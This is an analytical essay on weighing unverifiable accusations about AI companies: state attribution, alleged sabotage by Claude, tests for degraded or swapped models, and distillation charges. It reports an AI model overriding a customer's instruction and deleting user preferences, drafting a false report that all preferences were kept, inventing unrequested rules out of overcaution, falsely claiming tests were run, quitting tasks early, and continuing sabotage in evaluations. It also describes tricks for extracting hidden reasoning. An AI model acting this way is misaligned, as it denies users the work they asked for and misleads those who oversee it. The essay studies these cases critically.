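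An attacker that blame can't hurt will attack. One that is vulnerable to blame and expects it will attack only if it would gain more from the attack than it would lose from the blame. If the victim will stay silent unless it knows who attacked, a vulnerable attacker holds back only when it thinks the victim is likely enough to know. If the attacker would gain 2 from attacking and lose 8 from being blamed, it holds back when it puts that probability above 2/8, or 25%.

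Edwards and colleagues use the game to explain why states sometimes hold back from accusing a rival. Syria did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility it was building, because making an accusation without responding would have shown its weakness. Japan likewise avoided accusing China directly when China stopped exporting rare earths to force the release of a fishing captain. Iran did not immediately blame anyone in public for Stuxnet, the malware that attacked its nuclear programme, which makes sense if it thought it could not retaliate against the attackers.

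In 2016, mounting public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work. In 2008, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas accountable for rockets that another group had fired from Gaza, because Hamas was in a position to stop them. Blame of this kind is a way to apply pressure, and readers who take it as a finding about who fired the rockets will be misled.

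These cases support one of the sceptics' points, that the timing of an accusation may reflect politics more than evidence. They also show that a government's silence doesn't clear a suspect. But Edwards and colleagues explicitly exclude a victim that blames someone it knows to be innocent, so their game cannot show how often states lie. They chose the cases to illustrate the game and did not measure the payoffs, which they admit are hard to estimate.

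One of their results is that a victim rarely benefits from getting better at attribution, which gives accusers little reason to improve their evidence unprompted. If the attacker is invulnerable, knowing more about it changes nothing, and if it is vulnerable, greater confidence makes retaliation more certain without deterring the attack.

### What the UN experts agreed

Experts from 20 states, including China, Russia and the United States, wrote in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) that accusations against states of organising and carrying out wrongful acts "should be substantiated". They also warned that tracing an attack to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. A second group of United Nations experts repeated both points in 2021.

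This sentence appears in the 2015 report among the experts' "non-exhaustive views" on how international law applies. People often call it a UN norm, but it isn't one of the report's eleven voluntary, non-binding norms, which are in a separate chapter. The closest of those norms is only that states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution. The General Assembly called on member states to be guided by the report as a whole, which gives the sentence some political weight but doesn't make it binding.

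Even the verb, "noted", is weak. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, it is unclear whether the experts, who "noted" certain principles of the law of war in a neighbouring passage, had agreed that the principles applied or had only acknowledged that they existed.

The experts didn't say what counts as substantiation or who should see the evidence. According to an online guide to cyber law from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, international law does not oblige a state to publish its evidence. The guide lists Canada, France, Germany and Israel among the states that have said so. Britain's position, reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, is that there is "no general legal obligation" to disclose the basis for an attribution. Australia claims the right to attribute attacks "in its sole discretion". A government can therefore show its evidence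 to a few allies, or to nobody, and still claim that it has substantiated the charge.

The experts were also advising governments about accusations against governments. Their sentence doesn't cover Musk's charges against OpenAI, and it wasn't addressed to companies that accuse a state, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

Under international law, a state may sometimes answer a wrongful act with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal. If it takes them against the wrong state, it commits a wrongful act of its own, even if its attribution was reasonable at the time (CCDCOE). This increases the penalty in the refutation formula for governments that take countermeasures, but not for those that only make accusations. The penalty also has little effect unless somebody can show that the attribution was wrong, which is difficult while the evidence stays secret.

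### What a motive cannot show

An accuser with a motive to lie may still be telling the truth. Victims of real wrongdoing also benefit from being believed, and competitors have good reason to look for misconduct that nobody else would bother to investigate. Musk had an obvious interest in damaging OpenAI, but OpenAI may still have broken its promises.

Suppose a charge has a 20% chance of being true before anyone makes it, or odds of 1 to 4. An accusation from the careful laboratory, with its likelihood ratio of 10, raises the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. An accuser with a motive to make the charge whether or not it was true has a ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 20%. The sceptic may ignore that accusation but has no reason to think the accused is more likely to be innocent than before.

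To go below 20%, the sceptic needs further evidence, such as the absence of proof that should have appeared. If an accuser with a true charge would publish proof half the time, and one with a false charge never could, an accusation without proof has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. That lowers the odds to 1 to 8, or a probability of about 11%. This reasoning works well for an accuser who would lose nothing by publishing, but not for an intelligence service that never publishes anything, because it would be equally silent whether the charge was true or false.

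Sceptics can also be right to doubt a charge that later holds up. Edwards and colleagues recount that after the United States accused North Korea of hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, outside experts were unconvinced until further evidence emerged, including some from the FBI. The experts had good reasons to wait, but anyone who had taken the American government's motives as proof that the charge was false would have had to change their mind.

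An unsupported denial is weak evidence too. A company accused of hiding a failure may have more to lose than its accuser has to gain, and if outsiders can't check the charge, they usually can't check the denial either. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is also hard to check, because it concerns Anthropic's intent and the best evidence would be in the company's private correspondence. Sacks published none of that correspondence, and he was both a venture capitalist and an official who opposed the state laws in question. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should discount his accusation for the same reason.

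## Whether users can tell deliberate degradation from error

The dispute over Claude shows how much customers can learn from prompts, answers and their own logs. Anthropic admits that it once weakened the model's answers to some requests without telling users, but denies that it does so now. A developer whose project went wrong in November 2026 had to work out whether Anthropic had weakened the answers again or the model had simply made mistakes.

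### What Anthropic limited

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the backlash that began within hours over one paragraph about cutting-edge AI development. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the capability limits covered pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of a model's training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips.

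The card listed possible methods. The provider can change the text that reaches the model (prompt modification), add lists of numbers (steering vectors) to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction, or train a small set of weights that alter the model's behaviour (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). With all of these methods, the answer can still look normal to the customer.

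Anthropic estimated that 0.03% of traffic was affected. At that rate, a tester sending requests at random would have needed about 10,000 to have a 95% chance of receiving even one limited answer, and would then have had to recognise it.

In its *System Card* (2026), as revised two days later, Anthropic gave as its reason that Claude might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its top model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. After apologizing on 10 June, Anthropic began sending flagged requests to a weaker Opus model and notifying users. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also tell users when it rejected a request outright.

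In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, one user describes being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. Its work was so good that the user "would not know without explicit notice". This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a customer can fail to notice even a switch to a different model. The switch may also have been a false positive, since checking a preprint is very different from building a training pipeline. Anthropic had warned that visible limits might produce more false positives.

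Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), has another kind of limit. According to Cornelißen's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), the announcement disclosed that during training Anthropic had held back the skills that could most directly speed up AI development. In areas such as improving language-model architectures and optimising kernels (the low-level routines that run on AI chips), it put the model at about the level of Opus 5.5. Anthropic said that ordinary machine-learning research and coding were unaffected and that it altered nothing while the model was running. Because the limit is in the weights, users see no notice when a request runs into it. A customer who knows about the limit can choose another model for kernel work, but Cornelißen points out that its boundary is vague, so it might also affect work that users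 consider ordinary.

### What the accusers allege

On 24 November Schirano, the startup founder, wrote that Claude models would try to sabotage research "at every stage". MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that the post received nearly 3 million views. Schirano had built a tool called DoNotSabotage, which sends work intended for Claude to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon instead. Other developers then posted their own alleged examples.

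Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied on X on 28 November that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He attributed many of the reports to what the company calls overcaution, in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made up for itself during a long task. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that he also told Schirano that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is running. The second denial matters because a provider can weaken answers without training the model to do so, as Anthropic did in June. Together the two statements deny both methods, but they rest on the accused company's word.

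The word "sabotage" covered several different things in these posts:

| Explanation | What the user would see | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Broken code, slow training, unfinished tasks | Anthropic admits that Claude makes mistakes |
| The model overrides instructions | Work that contradicts what the user asked for, sometimes with a reason in the log | Keeper's logs, discussed below, are good evidence of this |
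| The company limits a capability | Weaker help on certain subjects, with or without a notice | Anthropic admits hidden limits in June and disclosed a training limit in November |
| The company orders sabotage | Faulty work made to look sound | Anthropic denies it, and nobody has produced evidence of an order |

Anthropic distinguishes between a model that acts on its own and a company that directs it. The June system card has a section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other large AI developers, and it treats this as a possible failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as intended). If Claude did this on its own, the customer would be harmed in much the same way as if Anthropic had ordered it, but Anthropic would be guilty of poor control rather than sabotage.

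### A pixel-art model and a matchmaking service

The most widely shared evidence came from Astropulse, a pixel artist who makes image-generating models. He posted two grids of images, one from a model built with Claude's help and one from a model built with Gemini Neon. The Claude-assisted model still produced broken figures after 24,000 training steps, while the other produced clean ones after 4,000. An article reposted on Freedom Bunker gives the fullest account.

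A training step is one update of a model's weights, and whoever sets up the run decides how many examples go into each update. At 8 images per step, 24,000 steps use 192,000 images, fewer than the 256,000 used by 4,000 steps at 64 images per step. So the step counts alone don't establish which model had more training. Arbus also objected that the Neon session "was started on top of Claude", which, if true, means Neon could build on Claude's work and avoid its mistakes. A fairer comparison would start both from the same files and also give Claude a turn at repairing Neon's first attempt.

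Astropulse's written complaints are more useful than the pictures because anyone with the code and the session log could check each one. He said that Claude built something different from what it had described, ignored explicit instructions, slowed his training runs and gave the model too few high-resolution examples. "Tests passed, it all looked good from my side," he wrote. A saboteur would want faulty code to pass its tests, but this also happens when one agent writes faulty code and then tests that share the fault.

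He added that none of this had happened with his earlier, smaller model. That would fit sabotage aimed only at ambitious work, but larger models are also harder to train. He also works on images, whereas the limits Anthropic has disclosed were aimed at language models and the hardware behind them.

Selection is also a problem. Astropulse ran his comparison after seeing other people's accusations. Suppose 1,000 developers did the same, and chance alone gave 2% of them a difference as dramatic as his. Twenty people would then have a striking pair of pictures to post, and few of the other 980 would post theirs.

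Jake Kozloski, who runs the AI matchmaking company Keeper, published much better evidence, including extracts from Claude's logs, Slack messages and the code. By his account, Keeper's machine-learning lead said on 20 October that the system should keep every preference members had expressed about looks unless it hurt accuracy. Claude agreed. Within 90 minutes, its helper agents (copies of the model working on parts of the task) had set aside ethnicity as a "protected trait", and then skin tone. Two days later, Claude told an engineer that members' preferences about skin tone would stay. Its review agent said a human should decide, but the agent repairing the code deleted the preferences anyway.

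Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code was so crude that a member who asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the blue eyes too. The same rule also removed preferences that mentioned freckles, because the system didn't track them.

These records support the charge that Claude overrode instructions, because they contain both the instruction and code that does the opposite. It is less clear whether Claude hid the change. Crémieux, one of two people whom Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer "the fix drops those preferences" and that the summary sent for review mentioned it in one line. Kozloski replied that no person had read every line of the code, at a company that ships about a million lines a week. But on 19 November Claude drafted a message telling the lead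 that every preference was in, and eleven minutes later it noted that one in seven sampled members had no usable preferences left. This looks more like a false report than an omission. However, Neon had summarised the timeline, and Kozloski had chosen and redacted the exhibits.

Almost nothing in the records suggests that Anthropic ordered any of this. A plan to hold back AI rivals would be unlikely to start with the preferences of people looking for a partner. The training limit in Fable 5.2 cannot be the cause, because the commit names Opus 5.5 as co-author and the preferences were gone more than two weeks before Fable 5.2 came out. A much simpler explanation is that the model had learned to treat race as a sensitive subject and did so even where the customer had told it not to. No published logs supported Kozloski's other charge, that Claude had "intentionally sabotaged" a model for estimating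 IQ.

### Audits by a rival and confessions by Claude

Kozloski found the Keeper rule by asking Neon, a competitor's model, to audit his code. He said he had simply told it to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. A developer called Wappy asked Neon to find where Claude Opus had added "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense" in 40 days of his work, and Neon labelled 142 of 413 commits "security theater". Any large program contains odd decisions, and an auditor told to find sabotage can easily label them as sabotage.

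Suppose Neon reports sabotage in 90% of sabotaged programs and, when prompted in this way, in 60% of innocent ones. Its report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises the probability of sabotage from 5% to about 7%. Nobody knows the true rates, but a developer could easily estimate the second by asking Neon the same question about old code written by people, with the authors' names removed.

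The mobile game developer Youssof Al Toukhi complained that Claude had written 58 unwanted policies into his game, one of which broke ad tracking for 60% of his test players. A screenshot of his own audit attributed only about 40 of them to AI agents, and the rest to teammates or to defaults that nobody had built. If his colleagues' work accounts for some of the unwanted policies, finding such policies is weak evidence of sabotage.

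An audit can still find effects that someone can measure. Astropulse said that one of his other programs ran 1.6 times faster after he removed Claude's changes. Anyone with both versions could time them. The result would show that the changes slowed the program, but Claude might have slowed it unintentionally, for example by adding a slow safety check.

A chatbot's confession is weaker evidence than either kind of audit. When one user pressed Claude about the Keeper story, it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop," and added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Soha reports an objection from Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, that chatbots nearly always apologise, even when they made the right choice, and that interrogating one after a frustrating session is a poor way to find faults.

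The way these systems work supports him. When a model is asked why it deleted something, it produces a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, if that is still available. It has no dependable access to the calculation that produced the earlier answer, and Anthropic's decisions about training aren't in the transcript. In the Keeper exchange, the user was asking Claude about logs from somebody else's project.

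Researchers at Anthropic described a similar weakness in an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Although it had no internet connection, it sometimes claimed to search GitHub and listed results, and at other times said it couldn't, depending on the subject of the search. Claude's denial that it deliberately degraded its work deserves no more weight than a confession. The June system card reports that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its statements about itself against evidence of its internal states.

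### The case for error

Some evidence for error comes from tests of the newest model. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*, a Russian article, reports figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. In 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research tasks, the model stopped without running an experiment. In repeated coding tests, it failed to finish work it could have done in 6–13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) also gives the 63% figure, but takes it from the same card, so the two articles don't corroborate each other.

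A customer whose research assistant quits before the first experiment could easily think that someone had told it to, and these figures don't clearly favour error over a deliberate limit. The rate of unfinished coding work rose between Fable 5.1 and the 5.2 models, and Anthropic held back certain research skills in the 5.2 models, so an accuser can fairly ask whether the limit caused the rise. However, the coding tests suggest the problem goes beyond AI research. Changes to the instructions and to the software directing the agent also reduced the early stops, so at least some of the missing work was within the model's ability. The best check would be to repeat the tests on a copy of 5.2 trained without the limit, which only Anthropic could make.

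Arbus said that overcaution also appears in Opus 5.5, which did not have the training changes, and in Anthropic's own work. The June system card gives examples of poor work inside the company that are easier to judge. Claude said it had tested something end to end when it hadn't, and reported that a production release was healthy without checking properly. Anthropic had no reason to sabotage its own engineers, so if customers see the same failures, an order to sabotage customers isn't needed to explain them.

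Claude has also got worse because of technical faults. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic attributed weeks of degraded answers to separate infrastructure bugs. One bug sent some requests to servers meant for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company balanced traffic. Another bug put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's tests had not clearly identified the problems, so users noticed a real decline before the company could explain it.

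In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, similarly suspected that the company had "nerfed" the model to save money or to free computing power for Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, backed her complaint with an analysis of 6,852 session files. Some of the other evidence was poor. One widely shared benchmark showed accuracy falling from 83.3% to 68.3%, but TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount* quotes an outside researcher, Paul Calcraft, who found that the two runs had used different sets of tasks. Performance had changed only modestly on the tasks that could be compared directly.

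Users who said Claude Code had declined were largely right. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were mostly to blame, then acknowledged a series of engineering mistakes. It still maintained that it had never intentionally reduced the tool's capabilities (Çıtak, 2026, *Anthropic denies intentional slowdown of Claude Code*). One contested change is hard to classify as either error or intentional degradation. Anthropic deliberately set the default amount of reasoning to "medium", which can make answers worse even if the company had no wish to damage customers' work. Users could restore the higher setting with a short command, if they knew about it.

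This history makes error a more likely explanation for any new complaint, but it also makes Anthropic's first denial less credible. The June limits, which Anthropic disclosed, show that the company had both a reason to weaken certain answers and the means to do it invisibly. Ordinary error and overridden instructions explain most of the November exhibits well, and an order to sabotage explains none of them better. A side effect of the Fable 5.2 training limit could still explain the cases that involve AI research on that model.

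Government testers have looked for sabotage that a model starts on its own. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe how the UK AI Security Institute uses models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and watches whether they undermine safety research. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* summarises a test of four later Claude models, in which none started sabotage unprompted. But when testers gave Mythos Preview a transcript in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage in 7% of cases. Similarly, in the last entry in Keeper's timeline, a different agent picked up the rule about skin tone and applied it to a new task. The institute tested models older than Fable 5.2, and tested them on safety research, so its results can't rule out that Fable 5.2 sabotaged a customer's image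 generator.

### A test that could decide

Guillaume Verdon, a technologist who posts as Beff Jezos, asked Anthropic for outside benchmarks showing that Claude does not sabotage machine-learning research. A customer or an independent laboratory could run such a test without Anthropic's help.

The tester first has to specify what triggers the suspected sabotage, such as a sign that the user is training an AI model that might compete with Claude. The tester then pairs each task that contains the trigger with an equally difficult one that doesn't. For example, the same fault in data-loading code could appear in a language-model project and a weather simulation, with only the names and comments changed. Claude gets each version in a fresh session, in random order. Graders judge the results using tests that Claude wasn't given, without knowing which model did the work or which version contained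 the trigger. They may need code with the revealing names removed so that they can't identify the version from its subject.

Testers should also give the same tasks to other models, because the AI versions may be harder than their twins despite efforts to match them. Suppose Claude fails 12% of the AI tasks and 5% of their twins, while a competitor fails 9% and 5%. Claude's gap is 7 points and the competitor's is 4, which leaves 3 points particular to Claude.

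Small differences take many runs to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates with and without the trigger, the usual approximation is

runs per arm ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a failure rate of 4% from one of 8% takes about 550 runs of each version of the test, assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 50 runs of each, the tester would expect two failures against four, which could easily be chance. Under the same assumptions, telling 4% from 13% takes only about 150 runs of each version, but telling 4% from 6% takes nearly 1,900.

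A comparison with another model takes more runs, because chance affects all four failure rates. If Claude fails 8% of the AI tasks and the other three rates are 4%, the tester needs about 925 runs for each rate. The runs should also cover many different tasks, since 550 attempts at a single bug give little evidence about research in general.

A company with a serious grievance could afford this. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a session used 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens (invented but plausible figures), it would cost $6, and 1,100 sessions would cost $6,600. Writing good twin tasks would probably cost more.

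The model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. The tasks should look like real work, and ideally be old jobs from a company's own files. A provider that wanted to hide sabotage could recognise a known auditor's account and give it normal service, so some sessions should run through ordinary customers' accounts.

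If the test found a clear gap, with Claude failing 8% of the AI tasks and 4% of the twins, and no such gap for its competitors, it would show that the subject of the work affects how well Claude does it. An order to sabotage could cause that gap, but so could the disclosed training limit reaching further than Anthropic intended, or overcaution triggered by words that appear in AI research. All three can produce the same wrong answers at the same rate.

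Further tests can narrow this down. If the gap disappears when the tester asks Claude to list the rules it has made for itself and drop the unnecessary ones, as Arbus recommends, overcaution becomes more likely. If the same prompts get worse answers from a competitor's account than from a new one, targeting becomes more likely. A difference between accounts could still be an error, because in the 2025 routing bug follow-up requests tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some customers got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Evidence of intent would still have to come from Anthropic's training records, configuration changes and internal messages.

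The session IDs that Arbus asked for could help in individual cases, because they let Anthropic find its own records. Astropulse said he was collecting a packet for the company. But Anthropic, the accused party, would be doing the checking, and would have to do it while the records still existed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for its Mythos models in June.

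### Detecting a swapped model

A simpler suspicion is that a provider sells access to one model and serves a cheaper one. Statisticians can test for this without judging whether any answer is good. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from an API, the interface through which customers' programs reach a model, with answers from a trusted copy of the same model. Their method measures how similar the texts are and calculates

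distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. If answers within each set have an average similarity of 0.60 but answers from different sets have an average similarity of only 0.55, the distance is 0.10. To see whether chance could explain that, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and counts how often the distance is at least that large.

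Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 produced a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had published. This doesn't prove that the 11 providers were cheating, because some may have stored the weights with fewer digits to save memory or made mistakes in the software.

A provider can make this test much weaker by swapping the model for only some requests. Swapping it for a random tenth of them reduces the distance to a hundredth of its value for a complete swap, because the distance is proportional to the square of the share swapped. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on text have trouble detecting partial or subtle substitutions. The probabilities a model assigns to each token are more revealing, but many commercial services don't disclose them.

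These tests also need a trusted copy of the model, which Claude customers don't have because Anthropic hasn't published its weights. They can instead compare the service with its own past behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely answer. Even a small change to the model can alter how often each token appears, so a customer who repeats these prompts regularly can detect an update cheaply. The customer still won't know whether the change was an upgrade, a bug or a cost saving.

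These audits would probably not have caught the hidden limits in Fable 5 with ordinary prompts. Anthropic served the unaltered model for about 99.97% of traffic, and squaring the remaining 0.03% reduces the distance to less than a ten-millionth. An auditor would have had to send requests about training pipelines or chip design and compare the answers with those of an unrestricted copy. Mythos 5 had the same weights as Fable 5, so one of the few partners with access to both might have been able to make this comparison, if Anthropic had not applied the same limits to Mythos.

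## Whether a developer can prove that a rival copied its model

Unlike a customer who suspects a provider of weakening its answers, a developer who suspects a rival of copying its model has the relevant logs. But it can't see what the rival did with the model's answers. OpenAI has accused Chinese competitors of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, since January 2025, and Anthropic has done so since February 2026. Neither company has published its logs.

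### How copying through an API works

In distillation, researchers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls distillation "adversarial" when the teacher's owner hasn't authorised it.

The copier starts with thousands or millions of prompts covering a skill it wants, such as fixing software bugs. It sends them to the teacher through the API, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to produce the rest. For each token in a saved answer, training tries to reduce

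loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30. When training raises that probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. Over millions of training answers, the student becomes likely to write what the teacher would have written.

A model's answers are more useful to a rival copying it if they include the model's reasoning, so providers try to hide that reasoning. Claude instead returns a reference, which Anthropic's servers use to look up the full reasoning when the conversation continues. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the text of its reasoning.

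The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes, and training then rewards the student for higher scores. The student doesn't have to be trained on any of the teacher's text, so there may be little of the teacher's style to find in it later.

The provider keeps its account records and the copier's prompts, and the student model may retain some of the teacher model's habits or mistakes. But the provider normally has no record of the decision to train on the answers, and if the copier deletes its training files, there may be no record anywhere. An exception is when the copier uses the teacher model to help with the training. Anthropic said that the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which would have left evidence of the training in Anthropic's logs.

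### What the accusers published

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had "some evidence" of distillation. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing the API's restrictions to take reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI published no account records or sample requests.

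DeepSeek gave its fullest answer that September, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on R1. Its researchers said they had not intentionally trained R1's base model on text from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages they collected contained many answers generated by those models. This would explain some resemblance without any misuse of the API. Outsiders can't check this account because DeepSeek has published the model's weights but not its training data.

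OpenAI made a more specific accusation in February 2026, when it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collect outputs, according to Just Security. This statement is more credible than a remark to a newspaper because knowingly misleading Congress can be a crime, but the committee would still need OpenAI's account records to check it.

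Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". However, it published only one sample prompt, an approximation of the real ones, and no account records or server addresses. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. It didn't name the partners, and none seems to have published its findings.

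In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) rounds the total down. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba. The totals are below.

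| Accused developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | Not stated | No total given |

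The two Alibaba figures are compatible only if the reported pace rose sharply. The June figure works out at 640,000 exchanges a day. Reaching 151 million by the end of July would take an average of at least 2.2 million a day after 5 June, which fits Anthropic's reported peak of nearly 3 million. An outsider would need the logs to tell whether the daily rate of harvesting more than tripled or Anthropic later attributed traffic to Alibaba that it hadn't counted in June.

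No independent investigator appears to have confirmed any of these totals. The accused companies' silence is also weak evidence. Reuters reported in October that Z.ai had not immediately responded to a request for comment (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*), but it may only have missed the reporter's deadline.

Elon Musk, a competitor of Anthropic, responded to its February charge by posting that the company was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" and had paid "multi-billion dollar settlements" (Techlusive, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors over pirated books, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk Accuses Anthropic Of 'Stealing Training Data' Amid Distillation Attack Fears* (2026). A note that Musk shared also mentioned a $3 billion suit over songs, but the $3 billion was the amount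 demanded, not a settlement. Musk therefore exaggerated a real case. His reply is relevant to how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not to whether anybody opened 24,000 accounts.

### From accounts to a trained model

A developer that accuses a rival of distillation is making three claims: that someone used accounts to collect answers from its model, that the rival ran the operation, and that the rival trained its own model on the answers. Anthropic's evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

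Anthropic should know whether the accounts existed. It also describes conduct that is hard to explain as ordinary use. In the September report, one developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different trick to extract Claude's reasoning, then used the tricks that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic also loses revenue when it acts on such findings. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* relays its statement that it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Anthropic probably believes its own charge if it gives up revenue over it, although the figure for the lost traffic also comes from Anthropic.

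Establishing who was behind the accounts is harder. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so developers there reach it through proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed harvesting requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Investigators therefore can't identify a company from the account alone and have to look at the individual requests.

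Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The strength of the match depends on the details, since a work email address in a request would be far better evidence than a job title and a city. MiniMax's traffic fitted its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch shows that the operators wanted the best available model, but other copiers would want it too.

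Even if a request is correctly matched to an employee, the employer may not have ordered the work. A few engineers might use Claude against company policy, though they would be unlikely to generate 151 million exchanges unnoticed. In court, the accuser would need more precise evidence. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that a contract binds only the parties to it, and that proxy networks make it hard to prove who acted, which account they used, what they intended and what measurable harm they caused.

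Anthropic published the least evidence for its claim about training. It stated as fact that Alibaba used the harvested reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It described software that converted Claude's answers into training data, and said that Alibaba's engineers used Claude to develop their internal systems, so Anthropic may have seen their code. But it didn't publish that code or explain how it knew which models were trained on the data.

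A company can also train on a rival model's answers without running any accounts of its own. Anthropic said SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. If so, Anthropic's logs would show the intermediaries' customers but nothing about SenseTime.

One of the September charges is much easier to test. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude almost 300,000 times in ten days and presented the answers as its Kimi model's. Anthropic said DeepSeek did the same to selected users of certain coding tools. Both companies publish model weights, so customers who saved the answers could compare them with answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model, using the kind of test Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed to detect swapped models. Customers could also compare them with Claude's. A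 match with Claude's answers would show that the company had served Claude, but not that it kept them for training.

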